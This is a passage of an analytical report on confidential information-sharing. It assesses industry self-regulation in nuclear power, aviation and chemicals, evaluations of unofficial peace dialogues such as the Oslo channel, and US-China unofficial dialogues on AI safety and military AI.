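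INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes its main tool, the plant review. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant. Some of them work for other utilities, which lent INPO more than 600 employees for short assignments in 2006. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies, examines maintenance and training, and writes a report on the plant's strengths and weaknesses. At a closing meeting, it privately tells the company's chief executive the plant's grade, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). As of 2007, INPO had not given a 5 for more than a decade.

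INPO keeps the details of each review private, even from other members, but it sends all members information about equipment failures and dangerous events so that engineers can look for the same faults at their own plants. Members may not use any of this information for commercial advantage. The borrowed reviewers also take home some tacit knowledge from watching how another company runs a reactor.

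If a utility ignores its review, INPO's chief executive goes to the utility's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and can finally suspend the utility's membership. Suspension would make it hard for the utility to get insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, already uses the review reports to judge whether it can insure a plant. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member. The threat may have been enough to make utilities comply, or INPO might have hesitated to carry it out.

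INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. Utilities are responsible for reporting their own violations, but if one fails to, INPO must make sure the NRC knows, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), which is mainly about the chemical industry, quotes Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It reports that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case.

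The industry's figures improved greatly. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have made by running at full power all year, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 per cent, and most plants had no such shutdowns. The radiation dose to workers had fallen to about a seventh of its earlier level. These are INPO's own figures, but it would have been hard for a utility to hide how much electricity it sold.

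It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no American reactors outside it to compare with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities replaced worn-out equipment. Utilities had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns too, since an INPO executive told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Camacho also cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns to INPO's work. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit, because it spread methods from the best plants to the rest, but nobody can reliably measure its share.

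The reviews could also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel, which years of visits by INPO and the NRC had not caught. INPO afterwards blamed a weak safety culture at the plant and sent its members recommendations. By INPO's account, every American nuclear station carried them out, which is a clear case of knowledge transfer, though it came after the damage.

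This privacy kept some safety information from the public. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that about 12 times in two years, the NRC had decided against issuing a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry in private. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants but dropped it when INPO sent out its own warning. People living near the plants had no easy way to find out about the valves. INPO told the auditors that publishing its reports would make utilities less candid and lead them to aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence.

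INPO's work has also given the NRC a reason to inspect less. In 1982 the NRC cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar reviews. Camacho reports that in 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, defended plans to reduce inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If Rees was right that INPO's influence depends on the NRC's power, a weaker NRC would eventually weaken INPO too.

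### Airlines and their flight data

Two American airliners crashed in May and July 1996, killing 340 people. The White House set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore, which in February 1997 called for an 80 per cent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years (Matthews, *A Stellar CAST*, 2007). The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) took on the task for the airlines. Its members included airlines, aircraft manufacturers, unions and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

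CAST's experts began with reports of past crashes. They listed what might have prevented each one and ranked the possible measures by how much risk they would remove. The members then agreed on which measures to adopt and put them into practice. By 2000 the initiative was addressing the problems behind more than three-quarters of the fatal commercial accidents of 1988 to 1997, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety*. Airlines adopted most measures voluntarily, but the FAA could also make one compulsory, as it did with an improved cockpit system that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground.

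As crashes became rarer, there was less to learn from them, so in 2007 the FAA and the industry started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS), a pooled database of ordinary flights. It draws on flight recorders and on reports that pilots and other staff file about their own mistakes. Usually, a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reads each report and decides on a remedy, such as more training. The employee normally escapes punishment unless the act was deliberate or criminal. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the pooled data and removes the identities of crews and airlines before anyone else sees the results. An airline can compare its own record with the industry average but cannot look up a competitor's.

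Suppose five airlines fly to an airport surrounded by hills, and each records two or three ground-proximity warnings there in a year. Each airline, seeing only its own data, would probably blame its crews. Pooling the data would reveal 12 warnings, all on the same turn, which suggests that the route is at fault. Airlines meeting without the FAA could find this problem, but they would need the FAA, which designs the route, to move it.

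The risk of death in commercial flying in the United States fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, slightly more than the target, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. The original goal, GAO notes, was for the rate of fatal accidents. That is a different measure, because the number of deaths varies from crash to crash, but the improvement was large by either one.

Supporters of information sharing often cite this figure, but it is weak evidence that confidential exchange works. ASIAS started in 2007, when nearly all of the decline had already happened, and CAST's early work relied mainly on accident investigations, most of which were public. The figure is better evidence for joint analysis by competitors and their regulator, followed by agreed changes. Even so, the FAA credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST, and part of the decline probably came from better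 aircraft and warning systems that airlines were buying anyway.

The later record is also good, but harder to interpret. The FAA's *Increase Aviation Safety* reports between 0.1 and 0.76 deaths per 100 million people on board in each of five successive years, against targets of 5.7 or more. With so few deaths, one crash can greatly change the rate. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found more than 15,000 occasions in the existing data since late 2021 when planes and helicopters had come close to each other there, but nobody had acted on these warning signs in time.

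### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Opinion polls showed that Americans blamed the whole industry, and the share with a favourable view of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it compulsory for members. Its ten principles and six codes together listed more than 100 management practices, but it set no limit on how much pollution a company could release. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress, and sent the association an annual report signed by its chief executive.

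The association arranged workshops where companies could compare methods, and its leaders relied on embarrassment to get lagging members to improve. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

King and Lenox tested the Responsible Care programme with data that companies had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 of these companies as members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large, so they owned about a third of the plants.

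Because some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, the study weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of the amount that triggers an emergency report when a company spills it. That amount is one pound for the most toxic substances and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the most toxic substances counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox estimated what a plant of each size and branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level. Suppose a plant should emit 100 units and emits 140. If it cuts its emissions to 126 the next year while similar plants fall to 90, it is still 40 per cent above normal and has made little progress compared with its peers.

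On this measure, the companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The second finding is less secure, because the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. But that test had little statistical power, since it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their pollution more fully at the start, which would have made them look worse. The study is better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

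King and Lenox suggest that a badly run company could use its membership as a "smoke screen", because outsiders could no longer easily tell it apart from a well-run one. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. The cuts sped up after 1990, but mostly among companies outside the programme.

The industry responded by promising a stricter programme. Terry Yosie, the vice-president in charge of it, told the student newspaper at Lenox's university that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). A manager at Georgia-Pacific, a member company, said that the company believed in the programme's goals but could not give details of its compliance. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business'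 *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the industry had at first resisted the findings, then responded constructively with outside checks and a procedure for disciplining members.

Outside certification became compulsory in 2005 but seems to have made no measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest benefit.

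The most favourable finding for Responsible Care concerns accidents before certification began. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69 per cent. That estimate is hard to believe. Members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12, according to the researchers' slides (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*). The large benefit appears only after a statistical adjustment for the kind of company that joins. It implies that without the programme, members would have had about 4.3 accidents a year per 100 plants, nearly four times the non-members' rate. Members did run larger and more hazardous plants, but the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level.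 A second method gave a more plausible reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants, or roughly 30 per cent.

### Why competition law distrusts private talks

American law has banned agreements that restrain trade since the Sherman Act of 1890. Competitors who know each other's plans can keep prices high without agreeing to. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers that had told each other, on request, what they were charging particular customers. The exchange kept prices steady even though the companies had not agreed to charge the same price.

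Agreements about safety can also do harm by ending the competition to be safer. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers over an arrangement to share technology for reducing exhaust fumes. The government alleged that the companies had also agreed not to race each other to develop and install the equipment, so that none of them would have to pay for it early. The companies settled without admitting guilt. A safety motive also does not excuse an otherwise illegal agreement. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed buildings.

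Information is most suspect when it is recent, identifies a company and concerns prices, costs, wages, output or product plans. A warning that a certain valve sticks raises little concern. But some safety information is also commercially sensitive. If other generators learn that a reactor will close for repairs in August, they can predict when electricity will be scarce. INPO's rules therefore keep power-market data out of the exchange.

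An intermediary can remove much of the risk by collecting figures from each company and returning only totals. If only two airlines report, each can subtract its own incidents from the total and learn the other's exactly, but if five report, each learns only the combined figure for the other four. Federal guidance from 1996, written for hospitals but widely followed elsewhere, treated a survey as fairly safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed to each statistic, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. The government withdrew the guidance in 2023, partly because modern software sometimes makes it possible to work out what a company contributed.

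Removing names does not reduce the legal risk of an agreement to act together, including an agreement to punish. King and Lenox point out that competition law often limits how a trade association can penalize members who break its rules. A group of companies that drives a competitor out of business for being unsafe looks much like one that does so because the competitor charges low prices. The chemical association could cite this difficulty with some justification. INPO had less need to punish anyone itself, because an insurer and a regulator could do it.

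### Who could check, and who gained

Private meetings took place in all three industries, so privacy alone cannot explain the different results. The industries differed more clearly in how they checked companies' conduct. An INPO team watches the operators at work, and a flight recorder logs every landing regardless of the pilot's wishes. Under Responsible Care, the association originally relied on each company's description of itself. Federal law required companies to report emissions data, which was better evidence, but two business professors, rather than the association, used it to assess how members were doing.

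| | Nuclear operators | Airlines | Chemical companies before 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence on a member's safety | Visits by outside reviewers | Flight recorders, staff reports, accident investigations | The member's own annual report |
| Outsider with power to act on it | Insurer and NRC | FAA | None within the programme |
| Cost of failing to improve | Loss of insurance, possible closure | New rules, possible penalties | Embarrassment, expulsion in theory |

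The disappointing results after 2005 show that an outside check is not enough by itself. This is probably because auditors certified management systems, and a company can have an excellent system for managing its pollution and still choose to emit a lot. Losing a certificate is also a much smaller threat than losing insurance on a reactor.

Profit may have mattered even more than checking. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that Responsible Care reduced accidents but not toxic pollution, though the same companies attended the same meetings about both. They explain that preventing accidents saves a company insurance and liability costs, and often only requires managers to pay attention. Cutting pollution usually requires expensive equipment, and most of the benefit goes to the neighbours. Nuclear operators also gained financially from safety, because a plant that ran safely ran for more of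 the year. Confidential exchange seems to have helped most where companies already stood to gain from being safer and needed to learn how.

INPO's work was easier at first because most utilities didn't compete for customers, so they lost little by helping one another. But INPO reported in 2007 that its members had kept sharing information after deregulation made some of them competitors, which suggests that an established exchange can survive a fair amount of rivalry.

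After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a national commission held up INPO as an example for oil companies, arguing that an industry's reputation depends on its worst performers. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reported that the commission also saw obstacles to copying INPO, which then had only 26 member utilities with 66 sites. Even within nuclear power, newcomers have hesitated to join. Camacho found that, of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have no plant that an insurer could refuse to cover.

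## What evaluations of unofficial peace dialogues found, 1990s to 2024

Since the 1990s, governments and foundations have paid for hundreds of unofficial meetings between enemies. Nobody collects data on these meetings comparable to the pollution reports, required by federal law, that let King and Lenox compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care. Researchers have therefore mostly had to ask organisers and participants what the meetings achieved. These people tend to be confident that the meetings changed the participants, but much less sure that they had any wider effect.

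### From the meeting to the government

Organisers generally expect contact to change the participants, who will then carry new ideas to officials and the public. The first expectation comes from the contact hypothesis in social psychology, which is that people who live apart from an enemy group come to think worse of it, and that well-designed meetings can reverse this. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), an evidence review for the US Institute of Peace, lists the conditions that help: a friendly setting, equal status, a shared task that makes participants depend on each other, and support from the institutions around them. A typical workshop has 15 to 20 participants. In one widely used design, they begin by blaming each other, go on to discuss the fears behind their positions, and only then work on joint proposals.

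The second expectation is policy transfer, and evidence that people left a workshop with more trust does not support it. Suppose a meeting has an 80 per cent chance of changing a participant's mind, a participant who has changed has a 25 per cent chance of getting a hearing from a decision-maker, and the decision-maker then has a 10 per cent chance of acting. The chance that inviting this person changes policy is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. A perfect workshop that changed every mind would raise it only to 2.5 per cent, while doubling the chance of a hearing would raise it to 4. (The numbers are invented, but organisers do have far more control over the workshop than over what follows.)

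### Who has evaluated the dialogues

Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy*, which RAND published in 2007, compared security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. Kaye followed ideas through three stages: participants absorb them, they spread among other influential people at home, and governments adopt them. Kaye found that the dialogues had the most effect at the first stage. They shaped what civilian and military elites knew and thought about regional security, but did not bring dramatic changes in policy.

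Six years later, graduate students at Princeton, working under the former American ambassador Daniel Kurtzer, interviewed 80 organisers and participants in Europe and the Middle East and watched several dialogues. Their report, *Bridging Divides* by Allen, Badr and colleagues (2013), recommends that the United States use Track II more. It refers to "a substantial amount of evidence" that Track II can be quite effective, but also acknowledges that independent outsiders had rarely tried to measure whether it works. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the evidence includes the organisers' own accounts.

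The US Institute of Peace review is a qualitative synthesis that looks for common themes across very different kinds of studies instead of calculating an average effect. One of the reviewers, Ronald Fisher, helped develop the problem-solving workshop, so the review isn't entirely the work of outsiders, but the reviewers are fairly frank about the gaps.

The most pessimistic evaluation is Paffenholz and Hashem's *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (2022), written for the Geneva organisation Inclusive Peace. They interviewed 31 people who had taken part in, organised or funded dialogues on the wars in Yemen and Syria, then discussed the preliminary results with 25 people in two workshops. They concluded that the dialogues had largely failed to influence official negotiations.

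| Evaluation | Design and material | What it judged | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaye, 2007 | Comparison of security dialogues in two regions | Changes in elites, spread of ideas, changes in policy | Participants supply much of the evidence |
| Allen and colleagues, 2013 | 80 interviews, some observation, earlier literature | Help to official negotiations | Most interviewees had a stake in the answer |
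| Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022 | 28 interviews with 31 people, two workshops | Reported influence on official talks in two wars | Confidentiality kept out many details, and official talks had stalled |
| Fisher and colleagues, 2023 | Qualitative synthesis of published studies | Effects on participants and on policy, separately | The studies of policy influence are mostly single cases |

### What contact does to the participants

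Most dialogues seem to change the people who attend them. Fisher and colleagues report that empathy and trust usually increase when a dialogue focuses on relationships, as more than half of the roughly 100 projects in an earlier survey for the institute did. A study of a dialogue between Georgians and Abkhaz, for example, found that trust increased, though researchers know very little about why.

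It is less clear whether the change lasts. Later studies have produced conflicting results, and some found that the gains disappeared after participants went home, especially if the fighting continued. The contact hypothesis would predict this, because participants who return to a society at war lose both the friendly setting and the institutional support.

The review also cites an experiment with a proper comparison group. Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren assigned young Christian and Muslim men in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of religious riots, to either mixed or single-religion computer classes. Mixed classes had little effect on prejudice, but the men in them discriminated less against the other group than men in separate classes did. If that result holds more widely, surveys of attitudes could miss a useful change in behaviour. But the men were learning to use computers, not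 discussing the conflict, and none of them was advising a government, so the experiment provides little evidence about unofficial dialogues between retired generals.

A before-and-after survey without a comparison group can easily mislead. Suppose participants' average trust in the other side rises from 40 to 55 on a 100-point scale during a year of dialogue. If the two governments also agreed a ceasefire that year, and this raised trust from 40 to 50 among similar people who had applied but not attended, the dialogue accounts for only 5 of the 15 points.

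### How the Oslo channel became official

The Oslo talks of 1993 are the most famous case of policy transfer. Israel had been negotiating with a Palestinian delegation in Washington for more than a year, with little progress. The delegation answered to the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), but Israel would not deal with the PLO openly, and until January 1993 Israeli law barred its citizens from meeting PLO members.

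That month two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, met three PLO representatives in Sarpsborg, a town south of Oslo. Fafo, a Norwegian research institute, hosted the talks and gave them an academic pretext. Neither Israeli held office, so the Israeli government could disown them if the talks leaked or failed. But Yossi Beilin, the deputy foreign minister, knew what they were doing. The channel was unofficial only on the Israeli side, because their main counterpart, Ahmed Qurei, was a senior PLO official.

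The group had a draft declaration of principles by the spring. In May Israel sent Uri Savir, the most senior civil servant in its foreign ministry, and a government lawyer soon joined him to rework the text. *Norway's Role in the Middle East Peace Talks* (Waage, 2005) traces how exploratory talks became official negotiations at the highest level, while Norway went from discreet host to active mediator. Israel and the PLO signed the agreement at the White House on 13 September.

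Carson (2012), in *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process*, classes Oslo as Track 1.5. By Wanis-St. John's definition, it was a government back channel from May at the latest. Supporters of Track II therefore claim somewhat too much when they count all of Oslo as their success. Even so, the first few months are an unusually clear example of transfer, because private citizens helped write a text that officials then took over and negotiated from.

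It is harder to say whether the two sides would have reached an agreement without the academics, because both already had reasons to look for one. Israel had elected a government in 1992 that promised to make progress with the Palestinians, and the PLO had lost much of its money and support by siding with Iraq in the Gulf War. The academics gave them a low-risk way to find out what the other would accept, which probably saved time and may have kept the attempt from failing.

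Allen and colleagues give some of the credit to the Harvard psychologist Herbert Kelman, who had run private workshops for influential Israelis and Palestinians in the 1970s and 1980s. Many participants later became official negotiators. That is suggestive, but Kelman invited people because they were influential, and governments choose negotiators for the same reason. Some of them would have become negotiators without the workshops.

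The same problem affects the Princeton group's other main example, Iran. Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister, and Puneet Talwar, an American official, had both attended unofficial dialogues before they negotiated the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013. The Princeton report compares the agreement's terms with earlier proposals from American participants, and they overlap considerably. But the oldest proposal, from 2008, would have allowed work on nuclear fuel in Iran only under a multilateral arrangement, which the agreement did not include. Later proposals came closer. Those from 2013, for example, called on Iran to stop enriching uranium to 20 per cent, but the six governments negotiating with Iran had already officially demanded this in May 2012. The participants may therefore have got this idea from the officials.

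A second Israeli-Palestinian channel shared Oslo's method, secrecy and some of its patrons, but differed in whether a leader was willing to use the result. In 1995 academics met in Stockholm, again directed by senior figures on both sides, and outlined a possible final peace settlement. A few days after they finished, an Israeli extremist assassinated the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, and his successor did not take up their plan.

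### What secrecy gained and what it cost

Secrecy let each side offer things it had publicly refused. Israel could discuss recognising the PLO, and the PLO could discuss a deal that left Jerusalem, refugees and settlements for later.

The secret Oslo channel was an early setback for the official negotiators in Washington, whose own leaders had bypassed them. Some of the Israelis among them privately believed they could have got better terms by dealing with the PLO openly. Their position may have biased them, but the claim isn't absurd, since experienced officials joined the Oslo channel only after the academics had drafted the main ideas.

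The public also had almost no preparation for the agreement. Israel's parliament approved it by 61 votes to 50, with eight abstentions, and approved the second Oslo agreement in 1995 by 61 to 59. On the Palestinian side, Hamas rejected the process from the start and attacked Israelis to stop it. Pruitt's warning about agreements that rest on too few people applies well to Oslo. But secrecy was not the only problem, because early polls found majorities in favour among both Israelis and Palestinians. Support fell over the following years of bombings, settlement building and missed deadlines. The negotiators' decision to postpone the hardest questions probably did more damage than the secrecy of their talks.

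Baskin writes in *The Oslo Peace Process Lessons Learned* that the process failed by all accounts. Waage, the historian of the Oslo channel, told Syse in *Searching the Archives for a Missing Peace* that she would have refused to mediate on Oslo's terms because she would not have believed the process could succeed. Oslo succeeded in moving ideas from unofficial talks into official policy but failed to make peace, and evaluators who count only whether officials adopted an idea will miss that failure.

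The record is incomplete. Norway's foreign ministry commissioned Waage to study the channel and gave her privileged access to its archives, but the files on the secret talks had disappeared. As the host, Norway also has a reputation at stake. The government's *The core of Norwegian peace and conflict diplomacy*, part of a policy paper for parliament, acknowledges that peace diplomacy became a foreign policy resource after the Cold War.

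### Influence or independence

Organisers who want to influence a government invite people with contacts in it. This creates what Herman Kraft, a political scientist who studied dialogues in Southeast Asia, called the autonomy dilemma. Participants close to the government have better information and are more likely to be heard, but they are less willing to criticise its position or think beyond it. Independent academics can speak freely but may have no one in government to report their ideas to.

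One interviewee in the study by Paffenholz and Hashem said that staff of the United Nations envoy to Yemen would ask the interviewee's organisation to hold a meeting on a question the staff were working on, or suggest questions for a meeting it had proposed. The staff sent an observer and received a report. This guaranteed the organisation an audience, but it also meant that the envoy's staff helped to set the agenda.

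Access to officials doesn't guarantee influence either. Fisher and colleagues cite a comparison by their co-author Esra Cuhadar of four Israeli-Palestinian dialogues that used similar methods. It was hard to get an idea into the official talks when it had reached only one of the two governments, however well connected the participants were, or when leaders did not want to press it. American and other mediators could sometimes bring an idea into the negotiations instead. Carson looked at two more projects, on the Old City of Jerusalem and on an international security force for a future Palestinian state. Both had recruited people with close ties to officials, but Carson could not tell whether this had worked because there were no official negotiations at the time in which their proposals could be considered.

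At Oslo, the organisers got around the dilemma by changing the participants. Academics explored possibilities that nobody yet wanted to be responsible for, and officials took over once the talks had produced something worth endorsing. This depended on Beilin, who could protect the academics and bring their draft to his superiors. Hussein Agha and colleagues, who studied six Middle Eastern dialogues of the 1990s, consider such a political patron essential. Their cases also include failures. A review of their book in Middle East Quarterly contrasts Oslo with the Israeli-Syrian discussions of 1992 to 1994, which produced no breakthrough.

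A dialogue can also approach a government indirectly. Another of the Yemen interviewees found it hard to reach Saudi and Emirati officials, so the organisation talked to think tanks and universities in those countries, knowing that their governments would be paying attention. When the researchers asked what this had achieved, the interviewee made the modest and believable claim that it didn't necessarily change minds but let people float possibilities and learn the governments' mood.

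### When a dialogue does harm

Allen and colleagues report that some participants leave a dialogue less confident that the two sides can agree. Organisers count this as a failure, though the participants may simply have learned something true. A more worrying possibility, which Fisher and colleagues list among the known risks of contact, is that people sent to meet an enemy group become more attached to their own.

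Participants can also face danger from their own side. In 1983 the Abu Nidal group, a Palestinian faction, murdered Issam Sartawi, a PLO official who had been meeting Israelis. In Yemen and Syria, people who join unofficial talks risk threats and reprisals, and women in particular have faced hostility and attacks on social media. These dangers are a good reason for confidentiality, and they mean a leak can harm a participant much more than it harms the foreign organisation that invited them.

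Unofficial talks can also take the place of official action. The United Nations and its partners set up advisory groups of Yemeni and Syrian women to bring their views to the envoys. Critics said that the groups had little influence, and that the Syrian one gave women an advisory role instead of seats in the delegations. Several interviewees called such initiatives superficial. A mediator under pressure to include more people can point to an advisory board without persuading the warring parties to accept anyone new.

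The wars in Yemen and Syria are a hard test for unofficial dialogue because the official negotiations were barely moving. One Syrian participant joined a group of experts that met only twice. The envoy passed the group's anonymous recommendations to both delegations. The participant never heard what became of them, but guessed that the government had "binned" them. Another interviewee said that without official talks it was difficult to see an end product. The same dialogues might have achieved more in a war whose leaders wanted to settle, but organisers often promote unofficial dialogue for conflicts in which official talks are stuck.

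The clearest traces of influence in these two wars come from public documents. Women's groups pressed for particular wording, and in August 2015 a Security Council statement on Syria called for women's participation in a political solution. In 2019 women got nearly 30 per cent of the seats on the committee that was to work on Syria's constitution. Outsiders can compare the campaigners' demands with these results because the demands were public. Interviewees who described confidential successes rarely gave enough detail for anyone to check them.

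### What anyone can conclude without a control group

None of the four evaluations used a control group. A few experiments have tested how contact affects ordinary participants, but no study has randomly assigned governments to a Track II dialogue or to none, and such a study is unlikely.

Bohmelt (2010), in *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, used data on 345 instances of Track II diplomacy in 70 conflicts, according to the Princeton report. The data suggest that official and unofficial efforts work better together than either does alone. But dialogues do not happen at random, and conflicts that are already close to settlement may attract more of them. Suppose that 50 of 100 conflicts are ready for settlement and end 60 per cent of the time whatever mediators do, while the other 50 end 10 per cent of the time. If 40 of the ready conflicts and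 10 of the others attract both kinds of effort, the conflicts with both will end 50 per cent of the time and the rest 20 per cent, even though mediation had no effect.

| | Ready for settlement | Not ready | Expected settlements | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both official and unofficial efforts | 40 | 10 | 24 + 1 = 25 | 50 per cent |
| Only one kind of effort | 10 | 40 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 20 per cent |

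Combining the two appears to raise the success rate from 20 to 50 per cent, although in this example it has no effect. Researchers can adjust for measurable features of a conflict, such as its length or number of deaths, but a leader's private willingness to settle is not in any dataset.

Practitioners reply that critics are asking for the wrong kind of proof, because the influence of a dialogue is slow and diffuse. Ideas pass through many people and change on the way, so nobody can say where they came from. One of the Yemen and Syria interviewees said that keeping channels open mattered more than tracing ideas to their origin. Others pointed out that some dialogues are not meant to influence official talks, and that pressure to show results could endanger participants.

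Much of this is true. Even a foreign minister who absorbed an idea at a seminar ten years ago may not remember doing so. But the same argument could be made for a useless dialogue, so it isn't evidence that dialogues work. Allen and colleagues reject it because there have been enough dialogues over enough years for researchers to compare them. They wanted funders to pay for independent evaluators and to survey participants before, during and after a dialogue. Kaye told them, much as other experts had, that the lack of systematic evaluation damages Track II's credibility.

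Surveys would improve the evidence about participants but not about governments. The best available way to study policy transfer is to trace a particular idea through documents, as historians can partly do with the Oslo draft. This can show that officials used a dialogue's work, but rarely that they would not have acted without it. Failure is often easier to establish. If a delegation never received a proposal, or received it after the decision, the proposal cannot have influenced the decision.

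Paffenholz and Hashem offer a checklist that would make such tracing easier. It lists 17 things a dialogue might pass on, from policy suggestions to a draft constitution, along with 11 possible recipients and 36 routes. Organisers mark beside each item whether they planned it and whether they achieved it. If they filled in the plan before the first meeting and named the officials they hoped to reach, an evaluator could interview those officials a few years later. The officials would have less reason than the organisers to judge the meeting favourably.

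## US-China AI dialogues, 2019 to 2026

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems, but their governments held no official talks about AI's dangers until May 2024. Private experts had begun their own talks several years earlier. The Beijing organisation Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety. One participant says such talks made a presidential agreement on nuclear weapons possible, and a modest version of that claim is probably true. It is much harder to find a safety method that a developer in one country learned from one in the other.

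### The unofficial channels

In July 2019, researchers from Brookings, a Washington think tank, attended a conference in Beijing and asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whether experts from the two countries could discuss AI and national security. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy held the first round that October. By January 2025 the group had met 11 times, in third countries or online, according to Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a webinar with the participants. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, recalled a fear that each country would build up its military AI because the other was doing so, with no channel to explain its intentions.

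The two teams soon found that they lacked common definitions, so they compiled a glossary. The organisers explain in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that they compared the definitions each government had published, rather than trying to agree on one meaning for each term. They started with six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". The glossary can show where the two sides use the same words differently, though it may seem a small result for five years of meetings. Kimmel points out that when Xi Jinping calls for "secure and controllable" AI, as he did in July 2026, he may mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. Two governments could sign a statement containing that phrase and promise different things.

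Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, said in the webinar that the experts had come to trust each other but tension between the two countries had limited their progress. David Edelman, an American participant, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. The two statements are compatible because Xiao was talking about a few dozen experts and Edelman about their governments.

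Another unofficial dialogue covered military AI at about the same time. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined it around 2020. An unnamed former official described its most instructive exercise in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. Participants played two invented countries after a faulty algorithm had caused one country's weapon to kill the other's pilot. They quickly saw that nobody would believe the death was an accident unless the weapon's owner had done extensive safety testing beforehand and been open about it. The Chinese side had preferred to discuss general principles, and the former official thought this exercise persuaded them to go into detail.

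The group then drafted standards for testing military AI and for investigating accidents. The Americans discussed their plans with Pentagon officials before a round in Thailand in May 2024 and arranged to report back. It is not publicly known whether either military has adopted any of the standards. At one session a Chinese participant proposed a 75 per cent safety level. When the Americans objected to a 25 per cent risk of an accident, he asked, perhaps jokingly, whether the toll would be "One dead American?"

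Scientists have a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023. Its leading figures include Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Participants talk in private but publish what they agree on. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

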